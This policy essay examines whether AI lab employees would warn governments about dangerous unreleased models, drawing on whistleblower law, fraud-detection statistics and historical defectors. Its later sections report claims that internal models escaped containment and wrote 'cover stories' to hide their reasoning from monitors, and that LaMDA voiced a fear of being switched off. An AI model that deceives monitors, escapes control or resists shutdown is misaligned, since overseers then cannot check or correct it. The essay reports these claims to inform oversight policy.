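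Equity can keep employees quiet even if no contract mentions whistleblowing. Labs usually hand over shares gradually, and most American staff work "at will", so the company can fire them without giving a reason. Suppose a tester joined with $4 million in shares that she receives in equal parts over four years. If the lab fires her after one year, she loses $3 million. Even if she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that reporting would get her fired at that point, it costs her $300,000 on average, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

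The stock market listings could make this worse for a time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a listing gives employees money they can plan around. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno attacked Dario Amodei's "alarmist approach" to AI while Anthropic was preparing to list in October 2026. A tester who sees a chief executive attacked for speaking about risk in general might expect colleagues to react badly to an alarming report about a particular model just before they can sell their shares.

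But a listing also gives staff a legal route they otherwise lack. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million. An award of that size would more than replace the tester's lost shares. She would need evidence that the lab had misled investors about Heron, though, and the lab might not have misled anyone if it had said nothing about Heron.

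### Being fired, and proving why

The tester's colleagues would probably have known that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Three fired OpenAI employees and the company give conflicting accounts of the dismissals. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's inbox, which she said she could still open because IT had failed to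 remove her old access. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord committing companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. All three campaign for whistleblowers or have worked inside a lab, so they are not neutral, but the dates are undisputed.

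None of the three researchers is known to have contacted a government, so this is not a case of punishment for an insider report. But other staff cannot tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. Careful employees have little to fear if OpenAI is right, but if the researchers are, even contact that was part of their job could get them fired. Employees who cannot rule that out have a good reason to avoid outsiders, including officials.

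In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues wrote, almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation.

SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes. The main deterrent is a lawsuit, but the employee has to bring it, and it may take years.

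The law also doesn't protect everyone who may use the anonymous internal channel. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. The Institute for Law & AI observed that someone who meets only the first standard has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

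### What surveys of staff have found

There are no good figures yet on how many lab employees hold back. The most relevant survey is one that AIWI designed with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part anonymously. AIWI asks them what concerns they have, how they evaluate those concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. To keep out impostors, it also asks about details that only someone inside the industry would know. AIWI says it will publish a report, but its survey page gives no sample size or results.

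Wilson and colleagues summarised the respondents to an earlier anonymous survey by the same group, then called OAISIS, as either unaware of channels for reporting concerns or afraid of retaliation for using them. In the few published quotations, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another had not known that any government channel existed, and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for something urgent, which is worrying for a government that hopes to hear first. These are individual answers from before SB 53, whose annual notices should since have made more employees aware of the channels, at least in California.

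In a survey that circulated in October 2026, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent losing equity.

The survey's 82 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for frontier labs. A marketing agency ran the survey, "AI workers" is a far larger group than lab staff, and someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass would count the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. The reasons people gave are more useful because they match what the anonymous lab employees described. Being blacklisted ranked slightly above losing equity, and laws against employer retaliation can do little to stop other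 companies from quietly declining to hire someone.

### The case for staying

Besides acting out of fear, a safety researcher may stay silent because she believes, sometimes correctly, that she can do more good inside the lab than outside it. Balesni worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans. Most outsiders could not hope to do that, and he could do it only while the company trusted him.

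The argument is especially strong for early warning, because an employee who loses her job can no longer see the next model. The tester might reason that Heron is bad but its successor will be worse, and that she should save her one report for that. If every tester reasons this way about every model, the government never hears from any of them. The reasoning is sound only if she would act next time and Heron cannot do serious harm before then. It also assumes that she will lose her job if she reports. If she could tell an official without the lab finding out, she could report Heron and still be there to see its successor.

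Loyalty makes employees' silence harder to interpret from outside. Lab staff often like their colleagues and believe in the company's mission, and many think their own lab is more careful than its rivals. A tester who believes that may worry that a report would mainly hurt the lab that had bothered to run the test, so she may stay silent even if she doesn't think the model is safe.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face breach at a rival company, and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). The Speaker of New York's City Council then asked Coxon to testify about a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Politicians will clearly listen to insiders,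 but Coxon's warning, like *Pacing the Frontier*, was about where the technology was heading, not about a particular test result.

### What evidence to bring

If the tester decides to go ahead, she needs evidence an official can check. The obvious choice is the transcripts of Heron's test runs, but they are among the lab's most closely guarded documents.

Federal trade secret law gives limited protection to an employee who is worried about an unreleased model but doesn't suspect a violation of law. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that staff can safely disclose trade secrets only when a violation is involved. If the employee copies the model's transcripts, she could therefore face a lawsuit or even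 prosecution. The copying would also give the lab a reason to fire her that, on paper, has nothing to do with whistleblowing.

She can reduce the risk by reporting the result without the method. Wilson and colleagues argued that a finding of serious risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even if the lab's training or testing methods are. "Heron broke into eight of our ten test networks" would not help a competitor build Heron, but an official who received only that sentence could not check it.

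The more details an employee gives a government to check, the more easily her lab can trace the report to her. If only 12 people have seen a test result, an anonymous report that cites it has at most 12 possible authors, and the lab's access logs may show which of them opened the file that week. Need-to-know restrictions make tracing even easier, because the most secret projects are open to the fewest people.

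Her safest course is probably to see a lawyer first, take no files, and tell the Attorney General what the test measured, when it took place and which documents record it. The state would then know which transcripts to ask the lab for.

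## How often insiders have exposed hidden fraud and secret weapons programmes

Nobody has counted how many lab employees have had to decide whether to tell an official about an unreleased model, or how many did so. A forecast about AI staff therefore has to use rates from other fields. Corporate fraud has the best statistics. Secret weapons programmes offer only a few cases, but those cases are more like that of a government trying to learn about a dangerous technology that somebody else is hiding.

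### Who first exposed large American frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to establish who first exposed each of 216 large frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. Strictly speaking, these are alleged frauds, because nearly all the remaining companies settled without admitting anything.

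"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" drew on about 800 news articles per case to identify who had started each scandal, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, it credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for warning the company's chairman.

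The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors 10.5 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such frauds, exposed about 7 percent.

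Employees were the first to expose 27 of the 216 frauds, or one in eight, if the frauds that companies revealed themselves are included. The true figure may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds. But Dyck and colleagues thought that few frauds could happen without several employees knowing, so most of the people who knew evidently said nothing.

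Of the employees who spoke out under their own names, 82 percent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. More than a third of all the employees who spoke out hid their identity.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14 percent of those in other industries. The rewards did not seem to encourage frivolous lawsuits, which made up a smaller proportion of suits in healthcare than elsewhere.

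After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened employees' job protection in 2002, their share fell from 18 to 13 percent, while the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent. The numbers are small, so the fall may be chance, and several reforms took effect at about the same time. Still, California's new protection for AI staff may not by itself produce many more reports.

### How much fraud stays hidden

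These percentages cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds go undetected. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the scandal they had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors had strong reasons to check them for fraud.

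The method compares these companies with everyone else. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds, then

detection rate = share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

Suppose investigators expose fraud at 3 percent of former Andersen clients but only 1 percent of other companies. Fraud was presumably just as common at the other companies, so normal scrutiny exposed a third of it. The economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, because companies that started committing fraud later might have been more careful.

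The economists assumed that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. Enron makes that sound doubtful, but they checked eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also assumed that scrutiny exposed all fraud, which is almost certainly false. This makes the estimate too high, because the calculation leaves out any fraud that escaped even the extra scrutiny.

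The detection rate was between 29 and 52 percent, depending on the type of misconduct. The economists' best estimate was 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45. At least two-thirds of corporate fraud therefore probably stays hidden in normal times.

Together, the two studies suggest that employees are the first to expose about 4 percent of all large frauds, because a third of these frauds come to light and an employee is the first to expose one in eight of those. The estimate is rough because the studies define fraud differently, but it is a better starting point for a forecast than 17 percent.

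### Why fraud examiners give employees more credit

Employees look much more useful in data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) uses investigators' descriptions of 2,402 cases they had worked on in 143 countries between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, so they uncovered about 24 percent of all cases, and some of the anonymous tips probably came from employees too.

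The difference is mostly in who the victim is. ACFE studies people who cheat their own employer, for example by inventing suppliers and paying them. The median loss was $104,000. An employee who reports this is helping the company, and often only has to tell a supervisor. Dyck and colleagues studied who made the fraud public when a company's managers had misled investors. An employee who exposes that kind of fraud acts against the people who run the company.

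A lab employee who tells a manager about a worrying test result is more like ACFE's tipsters, so ACFE's figures are a better guide to whether the lab's own leaders will hear about a problem. An employee who tells a government against the lab's wishes is closer to the employees in the other study, so that study's lower figures are the right ones for insider reports to a government.

ACFE also measured how long frauds lasted before detection. The median was 12 months overall and 24 months for false financial statements, the type closest to what Dyck and colleagues studied. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners or executives. Organisations with a formal reporting channel caught fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, although organisations that set up such channels may also be better run in other ways.

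### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union started work on biological weapons in about 1928 (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In about 1972 it began a second programme, which used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. That year it also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology business (Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*).

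The first senior insider to defect was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989, when the second programme had been running for about 17 years. Even if its workforce averaged half of its peak, people had worked in it for a combined total of roughly 550,000 years by then. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would produce a senior defector about every 110 years.

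The 110-year figure shows how well secrecy can work when a state combines fear with strict limits on what people know. It is not a forecast for AI labs, which are not police states. Smithson described four levels of access. New scientists often believed they were doing ordinary research on disease. At the second level they learned that the work was for defence against an American programme, and only at the third that it was for attack. Few people knew everything that went on, even in their own institute. Many objected to the work, but they were afraid to quit and had no journalist or politician they could safely tell.

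Western governments already suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of an accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site (National Security Archive). The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* attributed the outbreak to a facility there that the United States had long suspected of weapons research. By 1986 the American government was discussing the programme openly, in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*.

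Before the accident at Sverdlovsk, staff had complained of spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Senior officers heard about the accident afterwards, but nobody told the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow.

The West did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Davis (1999) wrote in *Nuclear blindness* that governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons, and that a senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in the year of the outbreak. Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

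Checking Pasechnik's account was slow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that Britain questioned him and shared the results with the United States, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989. The two countries protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, 15 months after the defection, and left more suspicious.

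Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme the same year. When Davis wrote in 1999, the check was still incomplete because Western experts had not been able to visit the defence ministry's own sites.

Asking Gorbachev would not have settled the matter. In a May 1990 letter that Hoffman published, the official responsible for the Soviet arms industry gave him a highly selective account of the programme. A government that questions a lab's chief executive could have the same problem, since even an honest chief executive may not have been told everything.

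The public also learned of Pasechnik long after officials did. The Spectator (1993) wrote in January of that year that the British press had never mentioned his name before. A government can receive an excellent insider report and keep it quiet for years, so public records of such reports, including any about AI labs, are bound to be incomplete.

### Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona in about 1958. Mordechai Vanunu worked at the site as a technician from 1976 to 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. The Sunday Times of London published his account in October 1986, about a year after he lost his job and some 28 years after the programme began.

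American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, so Vanunu did not reveal the bomb's existence to Washington. But American inspectors had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs, where Vanunu later worked.

The Sunday Times asked specialists to question Vanunu and study his photographs, among them Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, and the British physicist Frank Barnaby. The Sunday Times concluded from the plutonium production Vanunu described that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. The checks took only weeks because Vanunu had brought pictures and the experts knew what such a plant should look like. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

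Before Mordechai Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear weapons programme was published, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel was a democracy with a free press, so insiders can be in danger in democracies as well as dictatorships.

Pasechnik and Vanunu both revealed the scale and details of secret weapons programmes that governments already suspected. This is a hopeful precedent, because officials already know which companies are building the most capable AI and usually need the same kind of information from insiders.

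Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because undiscovered weapons programmes cannot be counted. Some discoveries also began without an insider volunteering information. Iraq's biological weapons programme, which dated from at least 1974, came to light mainly because United Nations inspectors pursued it after the 1991 Gulf War, although a senior Iraqi defector led them to much more evidence in 1995.

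### Rotblat's proposal

The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted to make such disclosures a normal part of arms control. He had left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to having one. He did not publicly explain why at the time. In a 1993 essay, he proposed "societal verification", under which a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every member country to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority.

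Rotblat's scheme was meant to change what loyalty requires. Vanunu's government treated him as a traitor, but under the scheme he would have been obeying his country's law. He would also have had somewhere other than a newspaper to report what he knew. Rotblat intended citizens' reports to supplement technical inspections.

Rotblat's scheme would have been weakest in the countries where it was most needed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it for two decades, so it could also have passed a law protecting informants and then jailed them. The scheme would still have had some value in such a country, because a defector could have pointed to a legal duty, but it would not have made defection safer.

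A duty to inform also has an ugly history. Soviet propaganda praised people who reported disloyal neighbours and colleagues, which made people afraid at work and even at home. An international authority would have to deal with false and malicious reports, and staff who fear being accused are likely to write less down and discuss less with each other. The duty could then lead to fewer early warnings, because staff who don't talk openly about test results are less likely to notice a danger.

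For AI labs, the proposal looks better as a right to report than as a duty. A lab employee could then report a result without having to prove she had a good reason to be disloyal, and her colleagues would not have to wonder whether the law required her to report them.

### What carries over to AI labs

AI staff are much freer to talk than Soviet scientists were. They can resign, travel and join a competitor, and California refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. People who change jobs take what they know with them, and Buck's account of hearing rumours from lab researchers suggests that much of it spreads. Employees also spoke to reporters within days of the Hugging Face breach becoming public. A frontier lab would find it very hard to hide a large programme for 17 years.

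A government cannot wait anywhere near that long. Suppose insiders exposed dangerous capabilities as quickly as investigators detect ordinary fraud, with a median of 12 months and the same chance in every month. The chance of exposure would be about 8 percent in the 42 days between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement, and about 33 percent over the seven months that Buck counted for GPT-4. With the 24-month median for false financial statements, the figures fall to about 4 and 18 percent. All four are probably too high, because the medians leave out frauds that nobody ever found.

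Fraud also gives insiders more chances to come forward than an alarming test result does. A company that falsifies its accounts has to keep doing it every quarter, and the evidence accumulates. A test result may matter for only a few weeks, until the lab releases the model or replaces it with a stronger one. An employee who takes a year to decide whether to speak can still expose a fraud, but her news about a model will be out of date.

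Lab staff also lack some of the motives that push fraud whistleblowers to speak. In about 35 percent of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew who the employee was, he or she seemed to have acted partly to avoid legal liability. The tester who finds that Heron can break into networks has committed no crime and would not usually break the law by keeping quiet. She would also get no reward under the False Claims Act unless the lab had defrauded the government.

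Officials could, in principle, check an AI lab employee's report much faster than they could check reports about the Soviet weapons programme. An official with access to the model can repeat a hacking test in days and doesn't need to search dozens of secret sites. But this only works if the lab has kept the version that the employee saw.

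## Weighing a report, and weighing silence

Suppose the tester calls an official on March 1 and says that Heron can break into well-defended networks. The official cannot test the model that day, and has to decide whether her word justifies calling in experts or approaching the lab. On most days nobody calls, and the official has to decide how reassuring that silence is. In both cases, the official compares how likely the call or the silence would be if the lab had a dangerous capability with how likely it would be if the lab did not.

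### A report and a silence in numbers

All the numbers in this calculation are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Start with a 5 percent chance that a lab has a particular dangerous capability it has not disclosed. If it does, an official will hear about it from staff only if four things happen. Each has an assumed chance, given that the earlier ones have happened:

- At least one employee sees the capability: 90 percent.
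- Someone who sees it recognises the danger: 60 percent.
- Someone who recognises the danger tells a government: 30 percent.
- The report reaches an official who is able to judge it: 70 percent.

These four probabilities multiply to about 11 percent (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), so staff would alert the government to about one real capability in nine. The official also needs the false alarm rate, the chance that a report of a dangerous capability arrives when no such capability exists. For example, an employee might misread a flawed test or believe a model's account of work it never did. This example assumes a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

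Now imagine 1,000 labs in this position. Fifty have the capability, and about 6 of those produce a report. Of the 950 without it, 19 produce a false alarm. Officials therefore receive about 25 reports, of which about 6 are right. As a formula:

P(capability, given a report) = (0.05 × 0.113) ÷ (0.05 × 0.113 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

One report raises the estimated chance that the lab has the capability from 5 percent to about 23 percent. The lab still probably doesn't have it, so the report would not justify shutting the lab down, but it easily justifies a week of testing. If the government's test would detect a real capability 80 percent of the time and never give a false positive, a clean result would lower the estimate to about 6 percent, slightly higher than before the report.

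Silence changes an official's estimate much less than a report does. About 975 of the 1,000 labs produce no report, including 44 of the 50 that have the capability. An official who started at 5 percent and heard nothing would therefore lower the estimate only to about 4.5 percent.

Even if employees were brave enough that anyone who recognised the danger was certain to tell a government, silence would lower the estimate only to 3.2 percent, because staff might still have missed the danger or reached the wrong official. Silence would halve the estimate only if the chance of a report about a real capability were roughly 52 percent instead of 11.

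*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains the philosopher Charles Pigden's term *defectibility*, which is high when the people keeping a secret would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. Somebody would probably have revealed such a secret if it existed, so the lack of a defector is a good reason to doubt that it exists. A lab employee who could lose millions of dollars in shares and would usually get no reward is in nearly the opposite position. Before drawing conclusions from a lab's silence, an official should find out what its staff would lose by speaking up.

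An official also shouldn't count every quiet month as fresh evidence, because whatever kept people quiet in January, such as a confidentiality agreement or a test that nobody ran, is probably still keeping them quiet in December. A year of silence would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 1.6 percent only if each month were as informative as the first.

### Seven witnesses or twenty

The 30 percent chance that somebody tells a government assumes that seven people have recognised the danger and that each has a 5 percent chance of speaking. The chance that all seven stay silent is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 0.30. With twenty people, it rises to 0.64.

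More witnesses also means more people who could raise a false alarm. If the 2 percent false alarm rate is for a group of seven, a group of twenty with the same rate per person has a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent. A report from the larger group is then weaker evidence than a report from the smaller one, even though the larger group is more likely to report a real capability.

| Assumption | Chance of a report if the capability is real | False alarm rate | Estimate after a report | Estimate after silence |
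|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people recognise the danger | 11% | 2% | 23% | 4.5% |
| Somebody is certain to tell | 38% | 2% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Twenty people recognise the danger | 24% | 2% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Twenty people, with more false alarms | 24% | 5.6% | 19% | 4.1% |
| Seven people, with frequent false alarms | 11% | 10% | 6% | 4.9% |

Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 3 to 5 percent after silence and from 6 to 50 percent after a report. It is therefore more useful for an official to find out how often reports are wrong than to interpret silence.

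A probability of 5 percent per person may be too high. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used a similar formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, for the chance that at least one of N people reveals a secret within a year. He estimated p from three exposed scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 0.0004 percent to 0.025 percent.

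Grimes meant these as lower limits, and he counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, although only 28 worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 in his formula, p is about 0.4 percent a year, and the chance that at least one of seven people speaks within a year is about 3 percent, not 30. His cases are all secrets that came out, which pushes the figure up. But he was counting public exposure, and a confidential call to an official is less risky for an employee than going public.

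Both calculations treat each person's decision as independent, which is unrealistic. Colleagues have the same managers and lawyers, and read about the same firings. Each may be waiting for someone else to speak first, or may assume that someone already has. Suppose that at one lab in five each person would speak with a probability of 25 percent, and that at the other four nobody ever would. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of seven people speaks falls from 30 percent to 17. With twenty people it falls from 64 percent to about 20, and adding more witnesses can't raise it above 20.

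Their beliefs also overlap. Seven testers may all have read the transcripts of one faulty test, or trusted the same respected colleague. In the first calculation, a report was 5.7 times as likely from a lab with the capability as from one without it. A second report based on separate evidence would multiply the odds by 5.7 again and raise the estimate from 23 percent to 63 percent. The estimate should stay at 23 percent if the second employee is repeating what the first one said.

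### LaMDA and Q*

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, produced hateful or discriminatory language. Its replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off, and he concluded that it was sentient. Managers looked into the claim and rejected it. In June 2022 he went public through the Washington Post and published an edited transcript of the conversations. He had also contacted congressional staff about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

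Lemoine's alarm was about whether LaMDA was sentient, not about any harm it could do. He had reported its words accurately, but a model trained on human writing can produce such words whether or not it feels anything. Confirming the whole transcript would therefore not have helped an official determine whether he was right. The public could try a smaller version of LaMDA in March 2023, when Google released its Bard chatbot.

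The second alarm came in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity, and Reuters linked the discovery to a project called Q*. The only skill Reuters described was solving school-level math problems. Reuters had two sources but had not seen the letter, and The Verge then cited a person who said the board had never received one.

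Q* turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The story was right that OpenAI had an important unreleased advance, but o1 did not threaten humanity. An official would have dismissed the news if they looked only at the school mathematics, or panicked if they believed the reported warning. They would have learned more from how fast the scores rose as OpenAI gave the model more computing power, which a researcher on the project could have told them in one sentence.

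The report about Q* also shows why an official has to write down which claim is being judged before deciding whether a report was correct. It was a good early warning of a major advance but a false alarm about a threat to humanity.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that decision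 alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon's posts drew 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

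These are serious statements from people in a position to know, but they give an official little to check. TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha called Hubinger's 10 percent a subjective probability with no verifiable calculation behind it, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch discussion. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is an exception. It reflects badly on his employer, and an official could test it by asking Anthropic for the plan.

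### More than two dozen sources on unreleased models

The most recent alarm is also the most relevant to early warning. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of what they told Axios concerns facts that an official could investigate, and some is opinion or prediction.

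| What the sources said | Fact or worry | What an official could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Fact | Scores for internal and public models on the same tests |
| These models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests | Fact | A log of each escape, with the model, the date and what it reached |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for monitors | Fact | Transcripts, next to records of what the model actually did |
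| Many employees doubt that the models can be released safely | Worry | An anonymous staff survey |
| Executives are out of touch with the risks and may put profit first | Worry | Records of past decisions to delay or release |
| Models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them | Worry | Nothing yet, because it is a prediction |

The claim about cover stories deserves the quickest follow-up. If it is right, monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning is already less reliable at these labs than outsiders would assume. A handful of transcripts could confirm the claim. The first claim adds little to what was already known from OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude.

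Some of the sources thought the control problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would exempt them from every rule that takes effect only on release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

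This disagreement makes a coordinated campaign less likely. But Axios's two dozen sources can't be counted as two dozen separate pieces of evidence, because several may have heard about the same test from the same colleague, and some did not work at either company. The published story also omits which model hid its reasoning, in which test, and when.

A news story about frightened employees should only slightly raise the estimated probability that their lab has a particular undisclosed capability. Frightened employees would probably talk to reporters whether or not the lab had it, given how fast the models they work with are improving. If the chance of such a story were 60 percent at a lab with the capability and 40 percent at a lab without it, the estimate would rise from 5 percent to about 7. A single tester who gave a date and named the test could change the estimate much more.

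### Whether the alarms are marketing

Critics say AI companies and their staff keep issuing warnings because fear sells the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepted that the risks may be real, but argued that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, because an AI that could wipe out civilisation sounds capable of handling a customer's emails. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment, and that their fantasy distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In June, before Coxon resigned, critics were already calling the warnings "fear-mongering" or a calculated move to win over investors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

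Some evidence suggests that the warnings help the companies. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that existential risk, if anything, worked in their favour, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. But according to the investor Paul Kedrosky, some people in finance feared that the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in a company and dilute their shares.

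Some also suspect that the companies want rules that only they can meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considered this the most popular version of the corporate-plot theory and rejected every version. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. People such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo risked a fortune in shares by leaving.

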